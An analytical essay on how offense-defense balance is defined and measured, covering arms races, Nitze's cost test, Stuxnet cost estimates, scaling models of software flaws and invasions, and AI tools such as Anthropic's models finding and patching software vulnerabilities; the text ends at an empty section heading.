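# Definitions of offense dominance and what they imply for surveillance and decentralized defense

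## What does it mean to say that offense is dominant?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of international security, is the ease of carrying out some kind of attack compared with the ease of defending against it. If attacking is easier, writers say that offense has the advantage or, more strongly, that offense dominates. Scholars first applied the idea to the capture of a state's territory through the defeat of its army. They have since extended it to cyberattacks, and the same comparison matters in the philosophy of catastrophic risk, where the question is whether a technologically advanced civilization can survive its own inventions. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, find that nearly all accounts agree on relative ease but differ beyond that. Much of the difficulty is that "easy" can refer to an attack's cost, its chance of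 success, or the damage it does for the money spent. A cheap attack may be almost certain to fail, while an expensive one that succeeds once may do more damage than a century of cheap ones.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in 1978, when writing about the security dilemma, in which states cannot make themselves safer without making their neighbors less safe. He wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first, about spending, is whether a state needs more or less than one dollar of defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second, about timing, is whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow, given the forces both sides already have. Most later writers,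 including Garfinkel and Dafoe, use only the spending question, and Garfinkel and Dafoe treat first-move advantage as a separate concept.

The relative cost of offense and defense can determine whether peaceful states that fear each other end up in an arms race. If a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense, a state that sees its neighbor arm can restore its safety by spending less than the neighbor did. The neighbor can then spend even less in reply, and the buildup gradually stops. If a dollar of defense offsets less than a dollar of offense, each reply has to be larger than the purchase that provoked it. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, lists ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely, including opportunistic expansion, secrecy and faster arms races. He adds that a mistaken belief that conquest is easy has the same effects. Europe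 before 1914 is the standard example. Most decision makers expected whoever attacked to win quickly and easily, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage.

By the 1980s, writers were using "offense dominance" to mean several different things. Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and found that the definitions were not interchangeable, because a hypothesis that holds under one may not hold under another. The problem is worst when someone applies a claim about armies before 1945 to the nuclear missiles that came after.

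Whether nuclear weapons favor offense or defense depends on the attacker's goal. No state can reliably stop a large missile attack, so offense has a nearly complete advantage if the goal is to destroy cities. But if the goal is to conquer a country that has the missiles, they favor the defender, who can destroy the conqueror in return. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) calls the nuclear revolution probably the best real case of something close to defense dominance. He grants that scholars still argue over whether the weapons are offensive or defensive, and that the superpowers ran an arms race that would seem unnecessary in a defense-dominant world. Scholars can agree on what the missiles do and still disagree about the balance because they have different attacks in mind.

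A claim that offense is dominant may mean that attackers have an advantage, that they have an overwhelming advantage, or only that attacking is easier than usual. Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls offense dominant when conquering is easier than usual, even if defending is easier still. Lynn-Jones objects that the balance is a matter of degree and that writers should reserve "dominance" for very large advantages.

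Work on new technology often addresses only how the balance between offense and defense will change. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), for instance, leaves open whether cyberspace favors attackers (scholars lean that way, but there is no consensus) and examines which way AI may shift the balance. Even the direction of the shift is disputed. *Deception and Detection*, an *International Security* article, argues that defense has more to gain from AI automation than offense does. Even if the direction were settled, a defender would still not know whether its defenses will hold, because a balance can shift toward offense for years and still favor defense. The safest usage is to call offense dominant whenever the balance favors the attacker, and to state the measure each time.

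### Whose balance, and for what goal

Garfinkel and Dafoe often prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance. They define a balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They read most accounts of how "the" balance has shifted over the centuries as describing just one of many balances, the one for European states trying to capture territory.

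In cyber conflict, the attacker's advantage depends on the attacker's goal. Most scholars and policymakers claim that cyberspace favors the attacker. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) examines that claim through a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged machinery in Iran's nuclear enrichment program. According to the Belfer Center's policy brief on the study, Stuxnet likely cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders, and it was relatively ineffective. The brief attributes most of the apparent offensive advantage in cyberspace to attackers who pursue fairly simple goals and defenders who manage their systems badly. The attacker therefore has less of an advantage when trying to wreck a centrifuge from another continent than when copying files from a careless company.

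Slayton also compares the value of the offensive operation, minus its cost, with the value of the defensive operation, minus its cost, rather than comparing costs alone. An attack that costs ten times as much as the defense may therefore still be worth making if what it gains is valuable enough. One case cannot settle the balance for cyberspace in general, and Slayton thinks sweeping claims about cyberspace are misguided because an assessment makes sense only for specific organizational skills and technologies.

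Her balance is what scholars call dyadic, meaning that it holds between two particular parties, such as England and France in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example. A systemic balance describes the relative ease of attack for a typical or idealized pair within a system of actors, such as nineteenth-century Europe. The two balances can differ, since an island with a good navy may be nearly impossible to invade in a century when invasion is generally easy.

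Lynn-Jones sorts the literature partly by whether the offense-defense balance applies to the whole world, to each state or to a pair of states. Jervis and some others hold that the technology available to everyone sets a single balance for the whole world at any given time. Van Evera adds military doctrine, geography, alliances and the popularity of governments, many of which vary from state to state. Other scholars measure the balance only between a given pair of states, and some of them think military skill matters more than weapons. A purely technological balance is simple, but technology may explain little about who wins wars. Van Evera's broad version predicts war well, but Richard Betts complains that it does so by including other causes of war, such as relative power. Lynn-Jones concludes that scholars should stop trying to agree on a single definition and accept that they have several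 theories.

To show what one worldwide value would look like, he imagines an annual exercise at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum, buys any existing conventional weapons at current prices, and has to hold a position. The attacking commander gets more and more money until the attack succeeds at a chosen rate, perhaps 70 or 90 percent of the time. The sum required is that year's balance. Repeating the exercise every year under the same rules would isolate the effect of new technology, but it would leave out most of what decides a real war, since real opponents differ in training, terrain and judgment.

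### The contest success function

The imagined exercise ties together what the attacker spends, what the defender spends and how often the attack works. Economists who study conflict express such a relationship as a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected outcome of an attack from what each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a general version of it:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is the success of the attack. E[S] is the expected value of S, or its average over many attacks under the same conditions. The function F gives E[S] for any A and D. If S is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, E[S] is the probability of success, so a value of 0.25 means that one attack in four succeeds on average. Normally E[S] rises as the attacker invests more and falls as the defender invests more.

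S, A and D can each be measured in several ways. For an invasion, S could be the area of the captured territory, its economic value, or simply whether the invasion succeeded. A and D could be dollars, military capabilities such as armored divisions, or the utility each side gives up to fight. Garfinkel and Dafoe think lost utility is often the most relevant quantity for strategy, but hard to measure. Dollars are easier to count, but drawing strategic conclusions from them requires further assumptions. The choice of measure can change which side appears to have the advantage. If one side pays five times as much as the other for each division, an analyst who counts money and one who counts divisions may reach opposite conclusions about the offense-defense balance in the same war.

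F has a value for every possible pair of investments, while an offense-defense balance is a single figure taken from F. Van Evera offers two ways to get that figure. One is to give both sides comparable resources and ask how likely a determined aggressor is to win. This gives a success probability, the chance that an attempt succeeds against the defenses in place. The other is to fix the chance of winning and ask how large an advantage in resources the aggressor needs. This gives a cost ratio, which is what the attacker must spend to succeed divided by what the defender spends. A ratio of 3:1 means that the attacker needs three dollars for each dollar the defender spends, so a high ratio favors defense.

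Neither figure shows how often attacks will happen or how long they take. They also don't show how much harm a successful attack does, unless the analyst has chosen S to measure harm.

Even for states, a balance that favors offense does not necessarily lead to a bad outcome. James Fearon argued in 1995 that leaders might be more careful when conquest is easy, because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) argues that states fare worst when the offensive advantage is intermediate. When the advantage is high, war is likely, but wars tend to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. When it is intermediate, states have to arm heavily to deter attack, and the wars that still break out are larger, longer and more destructive.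 Trager's conclusion depends on wars between states getting smaller as offense grows stronger, a pattern that would not hold for a weapon that made attacks both easy and enormous.

### Two ways to keep a civilization safe

Offense-defense theory originally dealt with states, which are few and mostly know who their rivals are. A technologically advanced civilization may also face attacks from a company, a sect or one person with a laboratory. The two broad regimes for dealing with all these attackers are surveillance and decentralized defense, and the choice between them depends a good deal on which measure of the offense-defense balance one trusts.

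Preventive surveillance is monitoring thorough enough to stop attacks while someone is still preparing them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it preventive policing and thinks civilization would need it if some future technology made devastation the default. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an online summary of his argument, quotes him as saying that present states lack means of "real-time surveillance and interception" reliable enough to make certain acts virtually impossible for any individual or small group, especially acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. Bostrom pairs preventive policing with global governance, because one country that didn't monitor its own laboratories could undo the work of all the others, and because a state may itself be the attacker. In terms of the contest success function, surveillance reduces the number of attempts that reach a defense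 without changing F.

Decentralized defense acts on F directly. Many independent actors (hospitals, firms, towns, households) hold protective technology, and no central authority watches everyone. Examples include air filters that remove pathogens from a building, quick software repairs, and local stocks of vaccine. Defensive acceleration is a program that aims to develop such tools faster than the means of attack. Nobody has to identify the attacker in advance, since a filter catches a pathogen whoever released it. But each holder decides how much protection to buy, so D varies from place to place and an attacker can look for places where it is low.

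To compare the measures, suppose that a civilization faces 100 attempted attacks of one kind each year. Each attempt costs the attacker $1 million. The defender spends $0.1 million per attempt and stops each one with a probability of 99.9 percent. An economist who compares the two budgets and an engineer who has to guarantee that nothing ever gets through would disagree about whether offense is dominant. These figures also don't show whether the attackers fear punishment, how long the defenders have to respond, or whether a successful attack means a stolen database or a pandemic.

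## Does defense win when it is cheaper than attack?

The claim that defense is cheaper than attack is about the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. Lynn-Jones gave the simplest version in 1995. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat one that has spent $1 million on defense, the offense-defense balance is 3:1. In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

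Garfinkel and Dafoe find that Lynn-Jones's definition makes a stronger assumption than Glaser and Kaufmann's, because it treats the ratio as constant. If $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to overcome $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie their ratio to the forces the defender actually has, so it could be 3:1 against a small army and 5:1 against a large one. Both definitions also assume that the attacker always fails below the required sum and always wins above it. That may be adequate for a simple model of a land war, but it fits badly with an attempt to disrupt a country's power supply by hacking, which may black out two cities out of ten, or none.

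Garfinkel and Dafoe drop both assumptions in a measure they call ratio-for-success. The analyst first picks a level of expected success, S*, such as an even chance of victory. The next step is to find the smallest investment that gives the attacker that much success against a defender who has invested D:

R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

Garfinkel and Dafoe inverted the ratio, putting the defender's spending in the numerator, so that a rise in the number would mean a shift toward offense. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. In the older literature a high value favors defense, so anyone comparing it with their paper has to check whose spending is in the numerator.

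Apart from that reversal, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is the special case in which S* is certain success. That case has no answer in the running example, because each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding and no number of such attempts makes success certain. If S* is instead one expected success, the attackers need 1,000 attempts, which take ten years at 100 a year. Together they spend $1 billion, although no single attacker has to spend more than $1 million. The defender spends $100 million. The cost ratio is 10:1 in favor of defense, or 0.1 in Garfinkel and Dafoe's form.

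This result depends on the defender paying only when someone attacks, as with a missile fired at an incoming missile. Guards, air filters and software monitoring cost money every day. Suppose the defender had to maintain the same protection at 1,000 sites, at $0.1 million per site per year. Over the ten years the defender would spend $1 billion, and the ratio would fall to 1:1. With 10,000 sites it would be 1:10, in favor of offense, though neither side's technology had changed. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI in cybersecurity. If the most capable models stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford to use them at every point where an intruder could get in, while attackers can still afford to use them against a few.

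### Arms races and Nitze's test

A cost ratio is most useful for working out whether a defender can afford to offset an attack. If the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is constant, a defender can offset an attacker who spends up to that ratio times the defender's budget. At 10:1, $100 million of defense offsets $1 billion of attack. At 1:20, the same $100 million offsets only $5 million, which may still be enough against a poor enemy. But at that ratio, a defender will lose any spending race against a rival of similar wealth.

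Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, turned this reasoning into a test in a February 1985 speech. The administration was then exploring defenses against nuclear missiles under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Nitze said that any new system had to be effective, able to survive an attack, and "cost effective at the margin." According to Costlow's *A Curious Criterion* (2022), Nitze explained that extra defense had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to add missiles to overcome it. Otherwise the defense might encourage the buildup it was meant to make pointless. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam recorded the Soviets' argument that they would have to increase their intercontinental missile force if SDI went forward, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

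The words "at the margin" matter because the next dollar can buy much more or much less than the average one. Suppose the attackers in the running example start sending decoys, which cost them $0.05 million each and cost the defender $0.1 million each to deal with. The average ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's starts at 10:1, but the marginal ratio is 1:2. With ten decoys per attempt, the attacker pays $1.5 million and the defender $1.1 million. With eighteen, the defender loses its cost advantage because both pay $1.9 million. Nitze's 1986 version of the test allowed for this by including the cost of countermeasures along with the cost of extra missiles.

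Estimates of that cost varied enormously. One Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* called this perhaps the most extreme statement on the subject and argued that the cost ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI. Both sides had an interest in the answer, and they were estimating costs for a system that nobody had built.

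Nitze's test also had a political use. Michael Krepon's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) describes it as a way for officials who wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons to hold back the deployment of missile defenses without opposing them outright. Their opponents could hardly argue for a defense that was easy to overwhelm. Krepon thinks the more ambitious defenses could not have passed the test.

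Costlow, who worked on missile defense policy at the Pentagon, argues that failing the test should not be enough to rule out a defense. He objects that the test assumes an adversary who knows the true costs, has money to spare, wants to spend it on beating the defense, and doesn't already believe it can get through. He notes that Russian officials say they already can. These are fair objections to using the cost ratio to predict what Russia or North Korea will do. His comparison with other weapons is weaker. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and an enemy could presumably sink it with something far cheaper, yet the United States still builds carriers. But a carrier does many things besides surviving missile attacks, whereas a missile defense that an enemy can cheaply overwhelm has lost much of its purpose.

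### What the target is worth

Costlow's best argument is that comparing the cost of defense and attack leaves out the value of what the defense protects. If the United States shot down ten North Korean warheads on their way to its cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles.

Cheap drones pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that stops it costs $1 million, a cost ratio of 1:20 in favor of offense. If the drone has an even chance of destroying a $100 million power station, the defender should fire, because spending $1 million avoids an expected loss of $50 million. At the same cost ratio, the defender should let the drone land if it is heading for an empty field.

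The cost ratio becomes important again when the attacker can send more. A thousand drones would cost $50 million and the interceptors to stop them $1 billion, and the defender may run out of interceptors while it still has power stations to protect. One interception may be worth its price because the target is valuable, but the cost ratio determines whether the defender can keep paying. Costlow's example of ten warheads shows only that an interception can be worth its price. For larger attacks, he adds that an enemy who needed more than 200 missiles to get through might hold back for fear of appearing to have begun an all-out nuclear strike. That argument relies on deterrence and would not reassure a defender facing drones.

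Attackers also consider how much success is worth to them. In the running example, an attempt costs $1 million and has one chance in 1,000 of success, so it is worthwhile only for someone who values success at more than $1 billion. Someone who values it at $2 billion gets an expected $2 million for each $1 million spent. The 10:1 ratio doesn't deter that attacker, because the expected return doesn't depend on how little the defender paid.

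Slayton proposes subtracting costs from value on each side, and her study of Stuxnet shows how much difference this makes. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, estimates that the attackers, the United States and Israel, likely spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran likely spent tens of millions on defense, a ratio of very roughly 10:1 in favor of defense. But both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely thinking much about costs.

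The attack was expensive because of the intelligence it needed. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton explains that people who run industrial machinery often pass on what they know by word of mouth. Computers didn't generally hold the methods and settings that controlled the pressure in Iran's centrifuges, so the attackers needed spies as well as hackers. She estimates that the attack delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. If a year of the program was worth $10 billion and a delay was worth a proportional share, a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, several times the likely cost of the attack. Stuxnet may therefore have been worthwhile for the attackers when measured by value minus cost, even though the cost ratio favored the defense.

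These figures are uncertain. Malone's (2012) master's thesis, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, reached the opposite result for the same attack, estimating that defending Iran's facilities cost seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent. Part of the gap may arise because his model includes the costs of hardware, software and personnel, whereas Slayton finds that intelligence was the main expense. Malone's general estimate is initially $1.32 of defense per dollar of attack, but it rises to $131 when he considers attackers and defenders in the aggregate. Because the ratio can change a hundredfold with the counting method, it is poor evidence about cyberspace as a whole.

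Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, raises a different objection, that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. The enrichment plant at Natanz was cut off from outside networks, so it was cheap to defend and costly to reach. Slayton replies that influential cases deserve study even when they are atypical, and that her estimates are good only to an order of magnitude. She doubts that anyone will get precise ones, because successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. Valeriano suggests getting the numbers from war games, much as Lynn-Jones imagined doing at Fort Irwin. When Slayton asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's annual defense exercise how many attempts a successful breach took, the organizer said that nobody counted, because counting would distract the attackers.

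### When either side can attack

So far one side has attacked and the other has defended. Rival states can do either, and then there are two ratios. An essay in The Course Correct works through an example with two imaginary countries. When Countryland tries to seize half of mountainous Nationplace, it must spend three times as much as the defender, a ratio of 3:1. When Nationplace tries to seize half of exposed Countryland, it needs only a sixth of what the defender spends, or 1:6. Multiplying the two gives what Glaser and Kaufmann called the compound balance:

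3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A compound balance of 1:2 favors offense, even though one of the two ratios favors defense. Attack is cheaper for Countryland, which must spend six dollars to offset each dollar of Nationplace's offense but only three to overcome each dollar of its defense. Attack also gives Nationplace more for its money, because each dollar it puts into offense makes Countryland spend six, while each dollar it puts into defense makes Countryland spend three. If Countryland then builds walls that let it offset each dollar of offense with one dollar instead of six, the second ratio rises from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1, and both countries do better by defending.

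A small country should also want to see both ratios, because their product can hide a large advantage for the attacker in one of them. If Nationplace were protected well enough to make the first ratio 100:1, the compound balance would be about 17:1 in favor of defense, but Nationplace could still take half of Countryland at a sixth of the defender's cost.

The essay then adds a third country, Stateground, which has a secret stock of biological weapons but has not used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. Countryland's new walls would contain the disease, so they improve its position against one neighbor but make an attack by Stateground far more attractive. The essay supposes that the compound balance with Stateground falls to 1:50. The geometric mean of 3 and 1/50 is about 1/4, so the system as a whole now favors offense, though the essay leaves open whether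 averaging is the right way to combine such numbers. The essay uses this example to dispute the belief that speeding up "defensive" technology is enough to make everyone safer. The example is contrived, since few walls stop a pandemic, but it still shows that a purchase that makes one attack harder may make another safer to launch.

Even between two states, an advantage for the defender may come at a high price. Trager and his co-authors, R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, describe the balance with a parameter that covers everything except arms that affects an attacker's chance of winning, including technology, geography and morale. It isn't a cost ratio, but their model shows how much states may have to pay to keep the peace. In its simplest version, two identical states each have resources worth 1 a year and spend *a* of it on arms. They share disputed issues worth *v*. An attacker wins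 with probability *p*. The loser disappears, and the winner takes everything and no longer needs an army. If *w* is the yearly prize of victory after the costs of war, and *δ* is the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year, a state prefers peace when

(1 − a + v/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 − a + p × w / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of sharing the issues and paying for an army forever. The right side is the expected value of attacking. Suppose *a* is 0.2, *v* is 0.4, *δ* is 0.9 and *w* is 1.45. Peace is then worth 10 and an attack is worth 0.8 + 14.5*p*, so attacking is worth more than peace once *p*, the chance of victory, exceeds about 63 percent. If war became so destructive that *w* fell below 0.92, attacking would be worth less than peace even if victory were certain. According to the paper that presents the model, nuclear weapons may work this way, by making war more destructive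 whatever the offense-defense balance.

The fuller versions of the model let states choose how much to spend on arms, which is why welfare is lowest when offense has an intermediate advantage. Welfare recovers as the advantage grows further, partly because striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states buy fewer arms. The paper's examples include Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold much land. New weapons and better organization then made conquest easier, and the country was united by 1600 and entered a long peace.

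Trager and his co-authors still think states are best off when defense has a large advantage, and they warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of attrition, as Austria-Hungary did when it invaded Serbia in 1914. The recovery in welfare also depends on the winner ending the rivalry by absorbing the loser, which a sect that destroys a city with a cheap weapon does not do. For a civilization worried about such groups, the model is more useful for its account of peace, in which defenses can succeed every year and still use up much of what they protect.

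### What a favorable ratio recommends

Taken alone, a ratio of 10:1 favors decentralized defense. If a dollar of protection offsets ten dollars spent on attack, then hospitals, firms and towns can buy their own, and a government can help those who can't afford it and fund research to bring the price down. The government has little reason to watch every laboratory, since surveillance is expensive and reduces liberty, and attackers already have to spend far more than defenders. This is much of the appeal of defensive acceleration. At a ratio of 1:10, a defender facing an equally rich attacker couldn't keep up by buying more protection, and stopping attacks while they are being prepared would look like a better use of the money.

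However, a far worse defense could have the same 10:1 ratio. Suppose the defender in the running example still pays $0.1 million per attempt but stops only half of them. One success then takes two attempts on average, which cost the attackers $2 million and the defender $0.2 million. The ratio is still 10:1, but successful attacks have risen from one in ten years to fifty a year.

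## Does the balance change when both sides spend more?

If an attacker and a defender both double their spending, the attacker's prospects may change even though the ratio between their budgets doesn't. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this effect scaling. They illustrate it with a defender who walls off a border. An attacker can walk around half a wall, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the invasion might have gone notably better for the defense if both sides had had twice the resources.

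To measure scaling, Garfinkel and Dafoe's "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" holds the ratio of the attacker's and defender's investments constant, for instance at 1:1, and works out how well the attacker can expect to do as both investments grow. In simple models of hacking and ground invasion, the attacker's expected success first rises and then falls, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

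### Ten flaws in a program

The hacking model is about zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Both sides search the same program, which contains N flaws. The defender repairs whatever flaws it finds, so the attacker can't use them. Each unit of effort turns up one flaw on average until none remain.

With effort A, the attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning N or A, whichever is smaller. With effort D, the defender finds min(N, D) and misses the rest. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the defender missed any given flaw the attacker found is (N − min(N, D)) / N. Multiplying the number of flaws the attacker finds by that chance gives the expected number of zero-days:

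E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort, the formula gives these values:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Up to effort 5, more searching on both sides gives the attacker more flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Beyond that, the attacker keeps finding flaws, but the defender has already repaired most of them. At effort 10 the defender has found every flaw, so even an attacker with a hundred times its budget would find none it could use.

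The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's investment changes as both increase. To expect to find one zero-day, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 if the defender invests 2, an effort of 2 if the defender invests 5, and an effort of 10 if the defender invests 9. The ratio is therefore about 0.6:1, then 0.4:1, then 1.1:1. Once the defender invests more than 9, no amount of effort is enough. Someone who measured the ratio when the defender invested 5 and assumed it was constant would wrongly conclude that this program would always favor offense.

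### Two armies at a border

In the invasion model, growth in both armies helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along the border, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. The attacker needs a large local advantage to break through (the traditional rule of thumb is 3:1), and only a limited number of troops can fight effectively in one place. When both armies are small, the defender is thin everywhere and the attacker gets through. As both grow, the attacker can break through at more points, until the defender has so many troops at each point that the attacker can't fit enough there to beat them.

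Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and an attacker who needs a 2:1 advantage. If each side has 1 unit in total, 0.8 units of the attacker's troops get through. If each has 2 units, 1.2 get through, and if each has 5, none do. A 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, which is much more complex and has several dozen parameters, produced the same rise and fall.

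### Why missile defense is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient, though not necessary, for this pattern. Local defense superiority means the attacker gains almost nothing at a point the defender has fully covered. Defensive saturation means a defender with enough resources can fully cover every point. Gap exploitation means the attacker can find a weakly defended point at some lower spending level. Aggregative success means the attacker gains something overall if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

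A warship defending itself with interceptors meets every condition except defensive saturation. A missile that the ship intercepts does no damage, some interceptors miss, and the damage depends on how many missiles get through. But to cover every path a missile could take, the ship would have to surround itself with a wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way and destroy one another. In the simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow, the expected number of hits is

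E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

More spending by both sides helps the attacker. A and D are now the numbers of missiles and interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. If P is 0.9 and Q is 1, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred.

The running example works the same way. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, and the defender still spends $0.1 million on each attempt. Successful attacks rise from one every ten years to one a year, while the cost ratio stays at 10:1.

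Swarms of armed drones may be closer to the software case. Defensive drones could hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

### New flaws and shared discoveries

In the software model, the number of flaws is fixed, but real programs gain new ones as programmers change them. A defender who has found all ten has to start searching again if the next version adds three. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated tools to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws, and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, predicts that developers will eventually run AI tools on their code before releasing it, so new software will contain few flaws.

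The stock also depends on the search tool, because a better one may find flaws that earlier tools could not. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then found and fixed 271 flaws in a later version while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The essay argues that this growth will not continue, because severe flaws are usually easy to spot once someone reads the code. Its guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods have together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the programs they examined.

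The assumption that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently was doubtful even before AI. In his Cambridge dissertation, Ozment criticized models of flaw discovery for relying on it. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that two or more people had separately discovered 12.7 percent of them, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9 percent. Still, if most flaws have only one discoverer, a defender's repairs will rarely remove a flaw that an attacker already knows about.

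AI tools seem to have made duplicate discoveries much more common. *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) says that reports to the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in about two years. Most of the recent reports are correct, and duplicates now arrive daily, which had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools. The kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

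In the model, the defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws. If both use the same tool and find exactly the same flaws, an attacker who puts in no more effort than the defender gets no zero-days. But attackers can deliberately search where defenders don't. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that they already focus on code they know automated testing has not covered. Shared discoveries also help the defender only after it has fixed the flaws.

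### What AI tools have found, and what defenders have fixed

AI mainly affects this model by letting both sides search more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, argue that the effects of having more of an existing capability are easier to foresee than those of a new kind of weapon. They warn that tools for finding flaws might help attackers most at first, even if defenders eventually find every flaw.

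In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview, the strongest tool, to selected defenders before any public release, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In the ten-flaw model, such a head start lowers the number of zero-days an attacker can expect. When the defender's effort is 5, an attacker still at effort 2 expects one zero-day, while an attacker also at effort 5 expects 2.5.

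But the head start may be short. According to security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Attackers have such tools too. Google's threat researchers found the first documented case of attackers using an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

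Defenders have repaired far fewer flaws than they have found. The table shows the counts for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The May figures come from a post by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
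| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. Most findings have not reached the people who could fix them. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those as real.

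People have to check each finding, report it and write a fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code are faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

These counts are rough, and most come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for a security company that sells competing information about flaws, but his comparison uses Anthropic's own records. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*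 (2026) criticizes the company for withholding details and rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Neither critic disputes that AI tools find many real flaws.

### How fast attack capability is growing

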